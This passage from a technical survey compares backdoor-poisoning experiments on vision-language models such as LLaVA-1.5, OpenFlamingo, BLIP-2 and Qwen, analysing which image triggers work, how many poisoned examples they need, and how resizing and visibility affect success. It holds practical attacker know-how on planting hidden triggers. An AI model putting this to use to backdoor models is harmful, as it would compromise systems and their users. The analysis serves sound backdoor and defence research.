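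## Experiments comparing several triggers in the same model

Calculation can show whether a trigger reaches the encoder, but training is needed to find out whether the model learns it. Four groups have each poisoned VLMs with several classifier triggers, and their main results conflict. A small patch succeeds almost every time in one paper and almost never in another. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the number of poisoned examples, which are often hard to see when the amount is given as a percentage.

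### Five image triggers in OpenFlamingo

In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang and colleagues poisoned OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Flamingo. They trained only the layers that connect vision to language, about a billion parameters, on captioning instructions. In the poisoned examples, the attacker's answers were sentences about a banana, regardless of what the picture showed.

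Four of their five image triggers are familiar: a 16-pixel patch of noise, noise blended over the whole picture at a ratio of 0.2, the WaNet warp, and the LowFrequency trigger. The fifth, InputAware, comes from an earlier paper by Nguyen and Tran and uses a neural network to generate a different pattern for each picture.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, every image trigger had an ASR above 76.1%. Liang and colleagues report ASRs for Blended of 97.6% on COCO and 99.5% on Flickr30K, another collection of everyday photographs, in a passage that gives no poisoning rate. WaNet and InputAware did worse than the other triggers across the rates tested. They attribute this to the careful adjustment these two triggers need during training.

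The choice of target word made little difference to the ASR. According to the study's *Supplementary Material*, the ASR on COCO was between 96.3% and 96.8% when "chair", "drugs", "bomb" or "weapon" replaced "banana".

For a test at low poisoning rates, Liang and colleagues compiled a larger training set of 350,000 examples. These are the results on COCO:

| Trigger | 0.2% poisoned (700 examples) | 0.5% (1,750) | 1% (3,500) |
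|---|---|---|---|
| Blended noise | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 16-pixel noise patch | 81.3% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| LowFrequency | 76.5% | 93.5% | 96.4% |

The main paper summarizes these results as success rates of up to 97% at 0.2% poisoning, which matches the blend's result but is higher than those of the patch and LowFrequency. Which of those two does better also depends on the test photographs. On Flickr30K, at the same poisoning rate, LowFrequency reached 96.3% and the patch only 64.9%. At 1% poisoning, all three triggers were above 96% on both collections, so they differ clearly only at the lowest rate.

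### A patch, stripes and a cartoon in BackdoorVLM

*BackdoorVLM* compares a 30-pixel noise patch at random positions, SIG's stripes and a blended Hello Kitty in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, both with about 7 billion parameters. By default, it trains the language model and the projector on 20,000 clean examples plus the poisoned ones and keeps the encoder frozen. It trains LLaVA-1.5 for two epochs.

The benchmark tests each trigger with all five attacker goals. In the concept swap, the model has to write "banana" in place of "car". In the goal where the model has to describe a different picture, that picture is the Mona Lisa. The table gives the ASR on LLaVA-1.5 in percent. Parentheses show how often the same model gave the attacker's output without the trigger, if that rate exceeds 5%.

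| Trigger and poisoned examples | Refusal | Added sentence | Harmful compliance | Car to banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 (26.1) | 17.1 (11.2) | 0.6 |
| Stripes, 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 (28.2) | 25.1 (10.1) | 8.6 |
| Cartoon blend, 200 | 97.3 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 70.2 | 93.8 |
| Patch, 1,000 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
| Stripes, 1,000 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 66.1 (16.3) | 68.3 | 92.3 |
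| Cartoon blend, 1,000 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 77.8 | 98.1 |

With 200 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of about 1%, only the cartoon trigger works. With 1,000 examples, or about 5%, the cartoon, patch and stripes all work for most goals.

The numbers in parentheses help to explain the failures. For harmful requests, the training data includes refusals without the trigger and compliant answers with it. A model that cannot detect the trigger is therefore trained on similar requests with opposite answers, and it complies with roughly the same share of requests in both conditions, as LLaVA-1.5 did with the patch (32.3% and 26.1%). The patch-poisoned model also called cars bananas in 11.2% of tests without a patch, because it had partly learned the attacker's answer but not when to give it.

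*BackdoorVLM* attributes Blended's success to the large area it changes. The stripes also change the whole picture, though, and at 200 examples they did no better than the patch. The size of the change does not explain it either. Take the 640 by 480 example photograph and suppose that the photograph and the trigger image typically differ by 100 brightness levels at a pixel. The sums of squared brightness changes are then roughly

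$$\underbrace{900\times100^2}_{\text{patch}}\approx 9\ \text{million},\qquad \underbrace{307{,}200\times20^2}_{\text{blend}}\approx 123\ \text{million},\qquad \underbrace{307{,}200\times\tfrac{40^2}{2}}_{\text{stripes}}\approx 246\ \text{million}.$$

By this measure the stripes are about twice as strong as the cartoon, yet they produced no refusals, while the cartoon had a refusal rate of 97.3%. A plausible reason is that CLIP learned from captions, which often name cartoon characters and seldom mention faint changes in brightness. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it does not explain why plain noise blended into images worked so well as a trigger in OpenFlamingo, although that attack used at least 700 poisoned examples.

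The benchmark paper also interprets the failure of the stripes as robustness to frequency-domain triggers. This is hard to reconcile with its results at 1,000 examples, where the stripes caused a refusal 98.8% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 can learn the stripes but needs more than 200 examples.

Longer training can partly make up for having few poisoned examples. With about 1% of the data poisoned, *BackdoorVLM* trained with the patch for up to five passes, and the ASR rose within the first few. The extra passes helped with attack goals that mainly concern text, such as a fixed refusal, but did not reliably help with those that require the model to misdescribe the picture.

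Qwen2.5-VL's preprocessor barely shrinks the 30-pixel patch, so testing the patch on this model helps show whether shrinkage is what makes it a weak trigger. With 200 poisoned examples, the patch caused refusals 5.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.0% on LLaVA-1.5. The cartoon did worse on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5, with success rates of 64.3% for refusals and 29.9% for the added sentence. Most of the patch's weakness with 200 poisoned examples must come from something other than its size when it reaches the encoder.

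### Whether a frozen encoder blocks a patch

In *VL-Trojan* (2024), Liang, Liang and colleagues argued that VLMs learn conventional image triggers poorly because their vision encoders are frozen. To fix this, they optimised the patch so that the encoder produces similar features for all images containing it. They paired the patch with a text trigger, and the attack activates when both are present.

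*BackdoorVLM* includes this attack and a simpler one that pairs the ordinary noise patch with a made-up word. In the basic version of both, LLaVA-1.5 learned to respond only to the text, which caused a refusal every time on its own, while the patch alone never did. Every poisoned example contained the text, so the model could learn when to refuse without using the patch. The result therefore doesn't show that the model was unable to detect the patch.

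The benchmark then removed the shortcut by adding counterexamples with only the text or only the patch, each paired with a normal answer. To fit them, a model has to detect both parts. The refusal rates, still with 200 poisoned examples, were as follows:

| Patch | Model | Text only | Text and patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | LLaVA-1.5 | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| Optimised (VL-Trojan) | LLaVA-1.5 | 9.3% | 98.8% |
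| Ordinary noise | Qwen2.5-VL | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| Optimised (VL-Trojan) | Qwen2.5-VL | 5.8% | 98.4% |

LLaVA-1.5 behaved almost the same with and without the noise patch but clearly responded to an optimised patch of the same 30-pixel size. This fits the argument in *VL-Trojan*, although the optimised patch also stayed in one corner while the noise patch moved around. Qwen2.5-VL detected both patches. Shrinkage may therefore matter after all, but only once the text strongly hints at which examples to compare.

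The optimised patch sits in the bottom right corner, where CLIP's crop would remove it from nearly every photograph. LLaVA-1.5 still responded to it, so *BackdoorVLM* must have padded its images or added the patch after the crop.

A frozen encoder does not stop a VLM from learning an ordinary patch when the attacker supplies more examples. In OpenFlamingo, 3,500 of them gave an ASR of 99.9%. *BackdoorVLM* also varied which parts of LLaVA-1.5 it trained, using the noise patch and about 1,000 poisoned examples:

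| Trained parts | Refusal | Car to banana | Mona Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 99.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 99.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projector | 99.3% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 99.9% | 77.1% | 98.4% |
| Language model and projector, with LoRA | 99.5% | 82.3% | 93.6% |

When the attacker's target was a fixed refusal, it made no practical difference which parts of the model were trained. It mattered much more when the attacker wanted the model to describe the Mona Lisa. Training the encoder as well raised the attack success rate from 59.5% to 98.4%, but LoRA reached 93.6% with the encoder still frozen. The lower rate may therefore be partly due to the training method rather than a limit set by the frozen encoder.

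In the supplement to the OpenFlamingo study, Liang and colleagues also ran their attacks on LLaVA with only about 3 million of its parameters trainable, and no trigger exceeded 3.2%. They concluded that the model could not learn the poisoned examples with so few trainable parameters, and they recommended restricting the number as a defence.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, obtained the opposite result on LLaVA-1.5. They trained only the projector, on 3,000 examples, and a patch trigger reached 99.4% on captions. The two-layer projector in the 7-billion-parameter version has about 21 million weights, seven times the number in the earlier test but only 2% of what Liang and colleagues trained in OpenFlamingo. The limit may lie between 3 and 21 million weights, but the learning rate, the number of passes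 or the poisoning rate could equally explain the difference. The recommendation therefore looks weak as a defence. All eight attacks failed in the earlier LLaVA test, so it provides no evidence about which trigger is best.

### A white square in four models

In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) mainly study a trigger based on mismatches between a picture and a question, but they also test patches as baselines. One baseline puts a white 20-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and another puts the same square at a random position. A third blends a picture of a bomb into the image at a ratio of 0.4.

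The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA for three passes over 5,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones. They trained separately on two sets of questions about pictures, VQAv2 and GQA. This table gives the ASR on questions about colour:

| Model | Corner square, VQAv2 | Random square, VQAv2 | Random square, GQA | Bomb blend, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
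| Qwen2-VL 2B | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 1.6% | 78.5% | 0.5% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 1.9% | 86.9% | 87.4% | 97.7% |

The corner square failed everywhere. For LLaVA-1.5, preprocessing could explain this. Zhong and colleagues used the Hugging Face version, whose default crop removes a square in that corner from a typical photograph. If they left the default on and added the square before cropping, most of their poisoned pictures would have reached the encoder without the trigger.

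Cropping cannot explain the other results in the table. On a photograph of the example's size, it would remove a randomly placed square in only about a fifth of cases, yet the random square did no better than the corner square on LLaVA-1.5. The corner square also failed on the two Qwen2-VL models and Llama 3.2 Vision, which do not crop images.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the encoder gives pictures with a small corner patch almost the same features as clean ones, and that stronger models detect subtler changes. The second idea seems incomplete, because with the same square and number of poisoned examples, Qwen2-VL 7B had an ASR of 78.5% after training on VQAv2 and 0.5% after training on GQA. The questions and photographs in the training set evidently matter as much as the model's strength.

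The gap between the corner and a random position is harder to explain, since a trigger that never moves ought to be easier to find. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the corner of a 640 by 480 photograph falls in the second tile, which is mostly padding, while a random square usually lands in the first. That might make the corner square harder for this model to detect, but Qwen2-VL 7B has no tiles and shows the same gap on VQAv2. Corner triggers can also work, since Zhang and colleagues reported near-total success on LLaVA-1.5 with a 30-pixel patch that was always in the upper left.

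The bomb blend worked in all four models, but its ASR should be interpreted with caution. In the example that Zhong and colleagues analyse, the attacker's target word is "Bomb". If the blend baseline used the same target, the trigger was a picture of the answer the model was supposed to give. That connection would be easier to learn than one between Hello Kitty and a refusal. The bomb's blend ratio of 0.4 is also twice that of Hello Kitty in *BackdoorVLM*.

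### How many poisoned examples a trigger needs

In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch worked on LLaVA-1.5 at a poisoning rate of about 5%, while Zhong and colleagues' patch failed at nearly the same rate. However, the benchmark used 1,000 poisoned examples and Zhong's group used 250. The benchmark's patch failed at 1%, which was 200 examples, close to Zhong's number. The next table sorts results by the number of poisoned examples. All the patches are at random positions. The attacker's goal is a refusal in the benchmark, the target word in Zhong's VQAv2 tests and a banana in the OpenFlamingo tests.

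| Poisoned examples | Model | Source | Patch | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | LLaVA-1.5 | *BackdoorVLM* | 0.0% | 97.3% |
| 200 | Qwen2.5-VL | *BackdoorVLM* | 5.2% | 64.3% |
| 250 | LLaVA-1.5 | Zhong and colleagues | 3.0% | 99.6% |
| 250 | Llama 3.2 Vision | Zhong and colleagues | 86.9% | 97.7% |
| 700 | OpenFlamingo | Supplement to the OpenFlamingo study | 81.3% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | LLaVA-1.5 | *BackdoorVLM* | 99.0% | 99.4% |
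| 3,500 | OpenFlamingo | Supplement to the OpenFlamingo study | 99.9% | 100.0% |

For LLaVA-1.5, 200 to 250 poisoned examples are too few for a small patch and 1,000 are enough, while a blend needs no more than 200. This also explains how Liang and colleagues got a patch to work at a 0.2% poisoning rate when a patch failed at 1% in the benchmark. Their training set was about 17 times larger, so the lower rate still meant more than three times as many poisoned examples.

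The number of poisoned examples does not fully explain the results. Llama 3.2 Vision learned the patch from 250 examples, and the patches differ in size and content. The number of training passes also matters, because a model that sees 250 examples three times has had 750 chances to learn the trigger. Still, the number of examples matters to an attacker who controls a fixed number of web pages or uploads, and it cannot be calculated from a poisoning rate without the size of the training set.

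Yang and colleagues instead chose a separate poisoning rate for each trigger, high enough for the attack to work well, because they wanted to test defences against strong attacks. The table shows the ASR before any defence, with only the adapter trained. Qwen3-VL is a later member of the Qwen-VL family, and the version here has 8 billion parameters.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
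|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.4% | 92.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Blended | 97.9% | 98.8% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| WaNet | 98.6% | 95.7% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| ISSBA | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

These figures show that all four triggers can work through a small trained adapter, including ISSBA's hidden code, for which no formula predicts the effect of resizing. They do not show that the patch is as easy to learn as the blend. If a trigger had needed five times as many poisoned examples, Yang and colleagues would have raised its poisoning rate, and its results would have looked just as good.

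Even at face value, the differences between triggers are small and inconsistent. On LLaVA-1.5, the patch ranks first for captioning and last for question answering. The captioning percentages are all consistent with a test set of 512 images, and if that was the size, the patch beat the blend by eight images.

Yang and colleagues also include TrojVLM and VLOOD, two attacks designed for VLMs that change the training procedure. On LLaVA-1.5's captions, TrojVLM reached 100.0% and VLOOD reached 81.6%. Both attacks make the model insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer, while the four classifier triggers make it replace the whole answer, so the two groups differ in task as well as in attack.

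### The disagreement over WaNet

Liang and colleagues found WaNet one of the weaker triggers in OpenFlamingo, while Yang and colleagues report 95.7% to 99.8% for it in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. The two groups probably did not use the same WaNet trigger, so the difference may not mean that the newer models are more sensitive to warps.

The OpenFlamingo study used Nguyen and Tran's settings, $k=4$ and $s=0.5$. Zhang and colleagues used $k=224$ and $s=1$ in their experiments on LLaVA. Yang and colleagues probably used the same settings as Zhang and colleagues, since they cite that work among those whose backdoor set-up they follow. Setting $k=224$ and $s=1$ produces a fine, fixed jitter rather than the smooth warp of the original, so a model could learn the trigger without detecting any bend.

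The two groups also seem to have handled Nguyen and Tran's noise mode differently. Zhang and colleagues turned it off. Liang and colleagues' OpenFlamingo supplement lists a ratio of 0.05 and a "cross ratio" of 2, giving a value of 0.1. It describes 0.05 as the share of pixels that the warp disturbs, which makes little sense for a warp that moves nearly all of them. In Nguyen and Tran's code, the same numbers would mean that 5% of the training pictures carry the trigger and another 10% carry a disturbed warp with the correct answer. If Liang and colleagues used the code that way, OpenFlamingo had to distinguish the attacker's warp from twice as many near copies.

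Random rotations of up to 10 degrees during training may have made the warp even harder to learn. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a 10-degree rotation moves the pixels at the edge by about 20 pixels, while the warp moves a typical pixel by a quarter of a pixel. Rotation also blurs clean pictures slightly, which hides the blur that a warp leaves. The supplement lists such rotations for only one other image trigger, InputAware, which also performed poorly. These two triggers may have done worst because their training conditions were the hardest.

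Resolution could contribute to the difference, since LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes 336-pixel images and OpenFlamingo's takes 224-pixel images, but both preprocessors shrink the original warp by similar factors. OpenFlamingo had about fifty times as many trained parameters as LLaVA-1.5's projector, which should have made the trigger easier to learn, not harder. The attacker's output was probably easier to learn in the later study, because every poisoned example uses the same string, "you have been hacked lol", while the banana sentences vary.

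WaNet, the original warp, also worked better in OpenFlamingo than the summary suggests. Like every image trigger in the study, it had an attack success rate above 76% at the 10% poisoning rate. When Liang and colleagues rewrote the training answers but left the pictures unchanged, its success rate on Flickr30K was 97.2% with longer answers and 96.3% with shorter ones. Its main weakness appeared when they redrew the training pictures in another style, after which it almost never worked on ordinary photographs.

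The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the triggers and the training methods. Settling it would require training the same VLM on each warp, with the same number of poisoned examples, both with and without the noise mode, which none of these papers does.

### Which rankings hold up

When the attacker has only a few hundred poisoned examples, a trigger blended over the whole picture works better than a small patch. Three independent studies found this in every model they tested at that scale, making it the most dependable ranking. The blends used noise, a cartoon and a picture of a bomb, so the result does not depend on one particular image.

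However, these studies compare attacks at the strengths their users chose, without matching the triggers for visibility. A bomb blended in at 40% opacity is obvious, while a white square 20 pixels wide is easy to overlook. Zhong and colleagues call their own blend easily noticeable and impractical for a real attack. The blend's advantage might shrink or disappear if its opacity were low enough to make it as inconspicuous as the patch.

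Whether patches or stripes work better as triggers depends on the attack's goal. With 1,000 poisoned examples in *BackdoorVLM*, the patch scored 34 points higher than the stripes on harmful requests but 27 points lower on the Mona Lisa goal. An average over all five goals would hide these differences.

Small differences between triggers deserve little weight, even within one paper. *BackdoorVLM* reports results for the noise patch on LLaVA-1.5 twice, once when comparing triggers and once when comparing which parts of the model are trained. Both sets of results use about 5% poisoning and train the language model and projector, so they should agree, but they differ by 0.3 points for refusals, 6.9 for bananas and 5.9 for the Mona Lisa. A five-point gap between two triggers is therefore hard to interpret. Results near the point where learning begins can vary much more, as they did for the random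 square in Qwen2-VL 7B.

A better way to rank the triggers would be to plot ASR against the number of poisoned examples for each one, using the same model, several training runs per point, and triggers that people find equally hard to notice. The low-rate test in OpenFlamingo comes closest, with three triggers at three poisoning rates, but it leaves out WaNet, ISSBA and SIG and does not measure how visible the three triggers are.

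## Experiments varying one patch or frequency trigger

It is hard to tell why one trigger succeeds more often than another when they differ in size, position, strength and training recipe all at once. Some researchers have changed one property of a single kind of trigger at a time. The most detailed results are for a small patch in BLIP-2 and for FreqDoor's change to an image's Fourier amplitudes.

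### A patch of four sizes in BLIP-2

In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained BLIP-2 to insert the sentence "I have successfully attacked this model, lol" into an otherwise accurate caption or answer. They froze the encoder and language model and trained only the Q-Former, the adapter that condenses the encoder's features into 32 visual tokens. By default, the trigger was a 20-pixel patch in the upper left corner, and the poisoning rate was 10%. Lyu's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), repeats these results and adds similar tests of VLOOD.

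The size test used captions from Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 photographs, and OK-VQA questions, which require outside knowledge. The third column is a calculation that assumes a 224-pixel image divided into 14-pixel encoder squares, with the patch in the upper left corner.

| Side of patch | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Encoder squares covered | ASR, captions | ASR, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
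| 5 pixels | 0.05% | 13% of one | 66.4% | 60.2% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 51% of one | 83.1% | 79.0% |
| 20 pixels | 0.8% | one, and parts of three more | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 30 pixels | 1.8% | four, and parts of five more | 100.0% | 99.5% |

Even the 5-pixel patch, which fills only an eighth of one encoder square, worked in about two-thirds of captions. The ASR rises steadily with patch size and shows no sign of a sharp threshold at the size of a square.

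A remark in the paper hints at the resolution of the pictures. Lyu and colleagues note that the 20-pixel patch takes up less than 0.8% of the image. It has 400 pixels, and

$$\frac{400}{224\times224}=\frac{400}{50{,}176}=0.797\%.$$

The same patch would cover only 0.2% of a typical Flickr photograph of 500 by 375 pixels. The researchers therefore probably pasted it on pictures that were already 224 pixels square, so the encoder received it at full size.

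An attacker who uploads an ordinary photograph doesn't have this advantage. BLIP-2 squashes the 640 by 480 example photograph to 224 by 224, so a patch would have to measure about 57 by 43 pixels on the original to reach the encoder as a 20-pixel square. A 20-pixel patch on the original would shrink to about 7 by 9 pixels, which puts its area between those of the 5-pixel and 10-pixel patches in the table. If the patch's area determines the ASR, and the model trains on the shrunken patch, the ASR for captions would fall from 97.9% to between 66% and 83%.

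### Position, colour and poisoning rate

The position of the 20-pixel patch made little difference:

| Position | ASR, captions | ASR, questions |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Upper right | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Bottom left | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Bottom right | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Centre | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Random for each image | 98.1% | 94.5% |

Zhong and colleagues' white corner square almost never worked in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL or Llama 3.2 Vision, but Lyu and colleagues' experiment had several easier conditions. BLIP-2 does not crop, and the patch seems not to have been resized. Lyu and colleagues also used more poisoned text, inserting the sentence into every caption of a poisoned photograph. Flickr8k's usual training split has 6,000 photographs with five captions each. If they used that split, a 10% poisoning rate meant about 600 photographs and 3,000 captions, compared with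 Zhong and colleagues' 250 poisoned examples.

In the test of poisoning rates, the ASR for captions was 97.3% at 5% poisoning, 97.9% at 10%, 98.6% at 15% and 99.2% at 30%, and the figures for questions were within 0.2 points of these. By the same count, even the lowest rate would have supplied about 300 photographs and 1,500 captions. The test therefore stayed well above the few hundred examples at which patches started to fail in LLaVA-1.5, and it cannot show whether this attack would also fail there.

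To test the effect of appearance, Lyu and colleagues tried six 20-pixel patches in the upper left corner: solid black, white and red, and Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 5, 10 and 20 brightness levels. They plot the results but don't give the ASR for each patch in the text. They describe the attack as consistently successful with all six, including the weakest noise, which is barely visible.

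That last result is surprising if it holds up. The sum of squared brightness changes is about 400 times smaller for noise with a standard deviation of 5 than for a solid square that differs from the photograph by 100 levels. Faint noise is also the most easily lost in resizing. The result supports the idea that a frozen encoder can pass on a very weak patch, but only for patches that reach the encoder at full resolution.

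TrojVLM, by Lyu and colleagues, adds a term to the usual next-token loss. The term rewards the model when each predicted word's vector points in the same direction as the correct word's, and is meant to keep the rest of the caption accurate. Removing it lowered the ASR by at most 1.5 points across three target texts and both tasks. BLIP-2 evidently learns the patch from ordinary training, and the extra term mainly improves the wording.

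### The smallest patches and false alarms

VLOOD, also by Lyu's group, used far more poisoned data. It trained on 3,000 clean examples and 3,000 poisoned copies of them, so half the data carried the trigger. The examples came from a different dataset than the test pictures because VLOOD assumes the attacker doesn't have the model's original training data.

Lyu reports an ASR of 99.7% for a 10-pixel patch under these conditions, compared with 83.1% in the TrojVLM test. This suggests the lower figure was not a fixed limit of BLIP-2's encoder. More poisoned data probably helped, although VLOOD also uses different loss terms. Lyu also tested six positions with each of four patch sizes from 15 to 30 pixels. All 24 combinations had an ASR between 97.2% and 100.0%, and the 15-pixel patch at random positions had the lowest.

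With so much poisoned data, however, the model may produce the attacker's text without the trigger. When Lyu trained with the ordinary loss alone, the ASR was 99.9%, but the model also inserted the text into 62.7% of captions for clean pictures. VLOOD mainly prevents this by adjusting the weights of the clean and poisoned examples during training. This adjustment alone reduced the rate for clean pictures to 0.0% and left the ASR at 99.9%.

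Lyu's baseline attacks on BLIP-2 had the same problem on some datasets. On COCO, a white square in the bottom right corner had an ASR of 99.2% but also caused false alarms on 32.8% of clean pictures. A patch at random positions had an ASR of 91.5% and a false alarm rate of 69.4%, so the trigger added only 22 points. On Flickr8k, neither attack produced false alarms.

### How FreqDoor changes a picture

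FreqDoor uses FIBA's method, which blends the amplitudes of two images within a mask of selected frequencies and keeps the phase of one. Prodhan and colleagues take the Fourier transforms of a clean photograph $x_c$ and a trigger-source image $x_s$. This gives the amplitudes $A_c$ and $A_s$ (the strengths of the component waves) and the phases $P_c$ and $P_s$ (the positions of their crests).

The mask $M$ equals 1 at the selected frequencies and 0 elsewhere. The new amplitudes are

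$$\tilde A=(1-M)\odot A_c+M\odot\big[(1-\alpha)A_c+\alpha A_s\big].$$

At the default mixing ratio, $\alpha=0.15$, a selected wave with an amplitude of 200 in the photograph and 1,000 in the source would get an amplitude of $0.85\times200+0.15\times1{,}000=320$. A wave stronger in the photograph than in the source would become weaker.

The attack then combines the new amplitudes with the photograph's own phase and transforms back:

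$$\tilde x=\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{Re}\,\mathcal F^{-1}(\tilde A\odot e^{jP_c}),\,0,\,1\big).$$

Taking the real part discards small imaginary remainders, and clipping keeps the pixel values in range.

The pixel changes differ from one photograph to the next, even with the same source image. Subtracting the clean amplitudes shows why:

$$\tilde A-A_c=\alpha\,M\odot(A_s-A_c).$$

The change depends on the photograph's amplitudes, and its position depends on the photograph's phase. To learn FreqDoor, a model therefore has to detect that the balance of frequencies has shifted towards that of the source, whereas it could learn a blended cartoon as a fixed overlay. If the mask includes frequency zero, whose amplitude sets the average brightness, part of the cue could be an overall shift in brightness or colour.

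The formula also requires both images to have the same height and width. The paper does not specify whether the researchers resized all the photographs to one size before adding the trigger or resized the source to fit each photograph. The choice matters less for low frequencies than for a corner patch.

### FreqDoor's success rates

Prodhan and colleagues trained only the adapter or projector of each model, with the same kind of word-vector term as TrojVLM. For questions, they trained on a set with full-sentence answers and tested on VQAv2 and OK-VQA. The model they call LLaVA is a later version with a Qwen language model, not LLaVA-1.5. The success rates were as follows:

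| Model | Flickr8k captions | COCO captions | VQAv2 questions | OK-VQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 99.6% | 89.3% | 99.6% | 98.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.8% | 83.6% | 92.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaVA | 98.4% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 89.6% |

These results show that a frozen encoder can preserve a frequency change well enough for a small adapter to learn it. The paper poisoned 40% of the training examples and tested no lower share, so the results don't show how much poisoned data the trigger needs. It also doesn't give the total number of examples. For comparison, *BackdoorVLM* poisoned about 1% or 5% of its data.

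Prodhan and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and weights and controls its training. Such an attacker could be a company that distributes a compromised model or a dishonest fine-tuning service. Someone who can only plant images on the web would control a much smaller share of the data and could not choose the loss or restrict training to the projector.

The results also omit false-alarm rates, which matter at this level of poisoning. Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms were rare. In a test described below, the researchers altered pictures so slightly that they were almost identical to clean ones, and the attacker's text appeared in 0.0% to 4.0% of the outputs.

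The drop on COCO is largest for LLaVA, at 44 points, compared with only 10 for BLIP-2. Prodhan and colleagues suggest that COCO's greater variety makes the link between trigger and text harder to activate. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the two models differ so much.

### Strength against visibility

Prodhan and colleagues varied the mixing ratio on test pictures without retraining the models. They measured visibility mainly by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where a higher value means that two pictures are more alike. For pictures with 256 brightness levels, it converts to a root-mean-square change per pixel of

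$$e=255\times10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}\ \text{levels}.$$

The table uses this conversion. Its ASRs for the default ratio are close to the earlier COCO results, so these tests probably used COCO images.

| Mixing ratio $\alpha$ | PSNR | Typical change, in levels | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33.0 | 5.7 | 24.4% | 31.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.15 (default) | 27.7 | 10.4 | 89.6% | 84.4% | 46.8% |
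| 0.25 | 24.1 | 15.9 | 99.2% | 94.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.35 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 54.0% |

Weakening the trigger from 0.15 to 0.05 removes most of the effect in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Strengthening it beyond 0.25 doesn't increase the effect in any model. LLaVA levels off at about 55%, so a weak trigger at test time is not the main reason for its poor result on COCO. Training LLaVA with a stronger trigger might still help, but this test doesn't cover that.

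The paper calls the trigger visually imperceptible, but that is hard to reconcile with a typical change of 10 levels at the default setting. A Hello Kitty blend at a ratio of 0.2 would make about twice that change, if the cartoon and the photograph typically differ by 100 levels. The trigger may still pass a casual look, because smooth changes can be difficult to notice. But the paper's evidence consists of PSNR and a measure of structural similarity, whereas Nguyen and Tran asked people to pick out their warped pictures.

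The PSNR figures also suggest that the tested trigger differs from the published formula. Under the formula, tripling $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.15 should triple the change from 5.7 levels to about 17, but it rose only to 10.4. An extra change of about 5 levels at every $\alpha$ would fit all four rows. The formula changes only the frequencies inside the mask, but the description of the test mentions an "unmasked-region mixing ratio" that stayed the same throughout, so the code probably blended some of the source image outside the mask as well.

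### Which frequencies activate the backdoor

In another test, Prodhan and colleagues limited the trigger to low, middle or high frequencies. They again changed only the test pictures, not the trained models.

| Band | Typical change, in levels | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.8 | 56.0% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Middle | 1.3 | 0.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| High | 1.1 | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

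Prodhan and colleagues conclude that the learned backdoor responds mainly to low frequencies. This is true of the models they trained, but it doesn't show that a VLM cannot learn a trigger at middle or high frequencies, because the test removed parts of one trigger the models had already learned. A model that learns to respond to a red square with a black border may ignore the border on its own, but another model could learn the border as its trigger.

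The middle and high versions were also much weaker, altering the pictures only about one-seventh to one-eighth as much as the low version did. Natural pictures have little energy at high frequencies, so blending 15% of one picture's fine detail into another changes it very little. In the mixing test, a typical change of 5.7 levels gave an ASR of only 20% to 32%, so a change of about 1 level would probably fail in any band. FTrojan avoids this weakness by adding a fixed amount to its chosen frequencies, however little energy the photograph has there.

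The low band alone doesn't account for the whole effect in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP either. With the full trigger, their ASRs on COCO were 89.3% and 83.6%. Both fell by about 33 points when only the low band remained, while LLaVA's ASR didn't fall. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP may have also learned to use the extra change outside the mask. Removing a separate change of about 5 levels from the default trigger would leave roughly 9, close to the 8.8 levels measured for the low band.

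A fair comparison would require training a separate model on each band and raising the mixing ratio in the higher bands until all three versions were equally visible. It would also require adding the trigger before resizing, because a small encoder input can't hold the finest detail of a large photograph.

### JPEG compression and blur

Prodhan and colleagues then compressed the triggered pictures as JPEGs or applied a Gaussian blur. The table shows the ASR after each change.

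| Model | JPEG, Flickr8k | JPEG, COCO | Blur, Flickr8k | Blur, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 64.0% | 55.9% | 61.5% | 57.6% |
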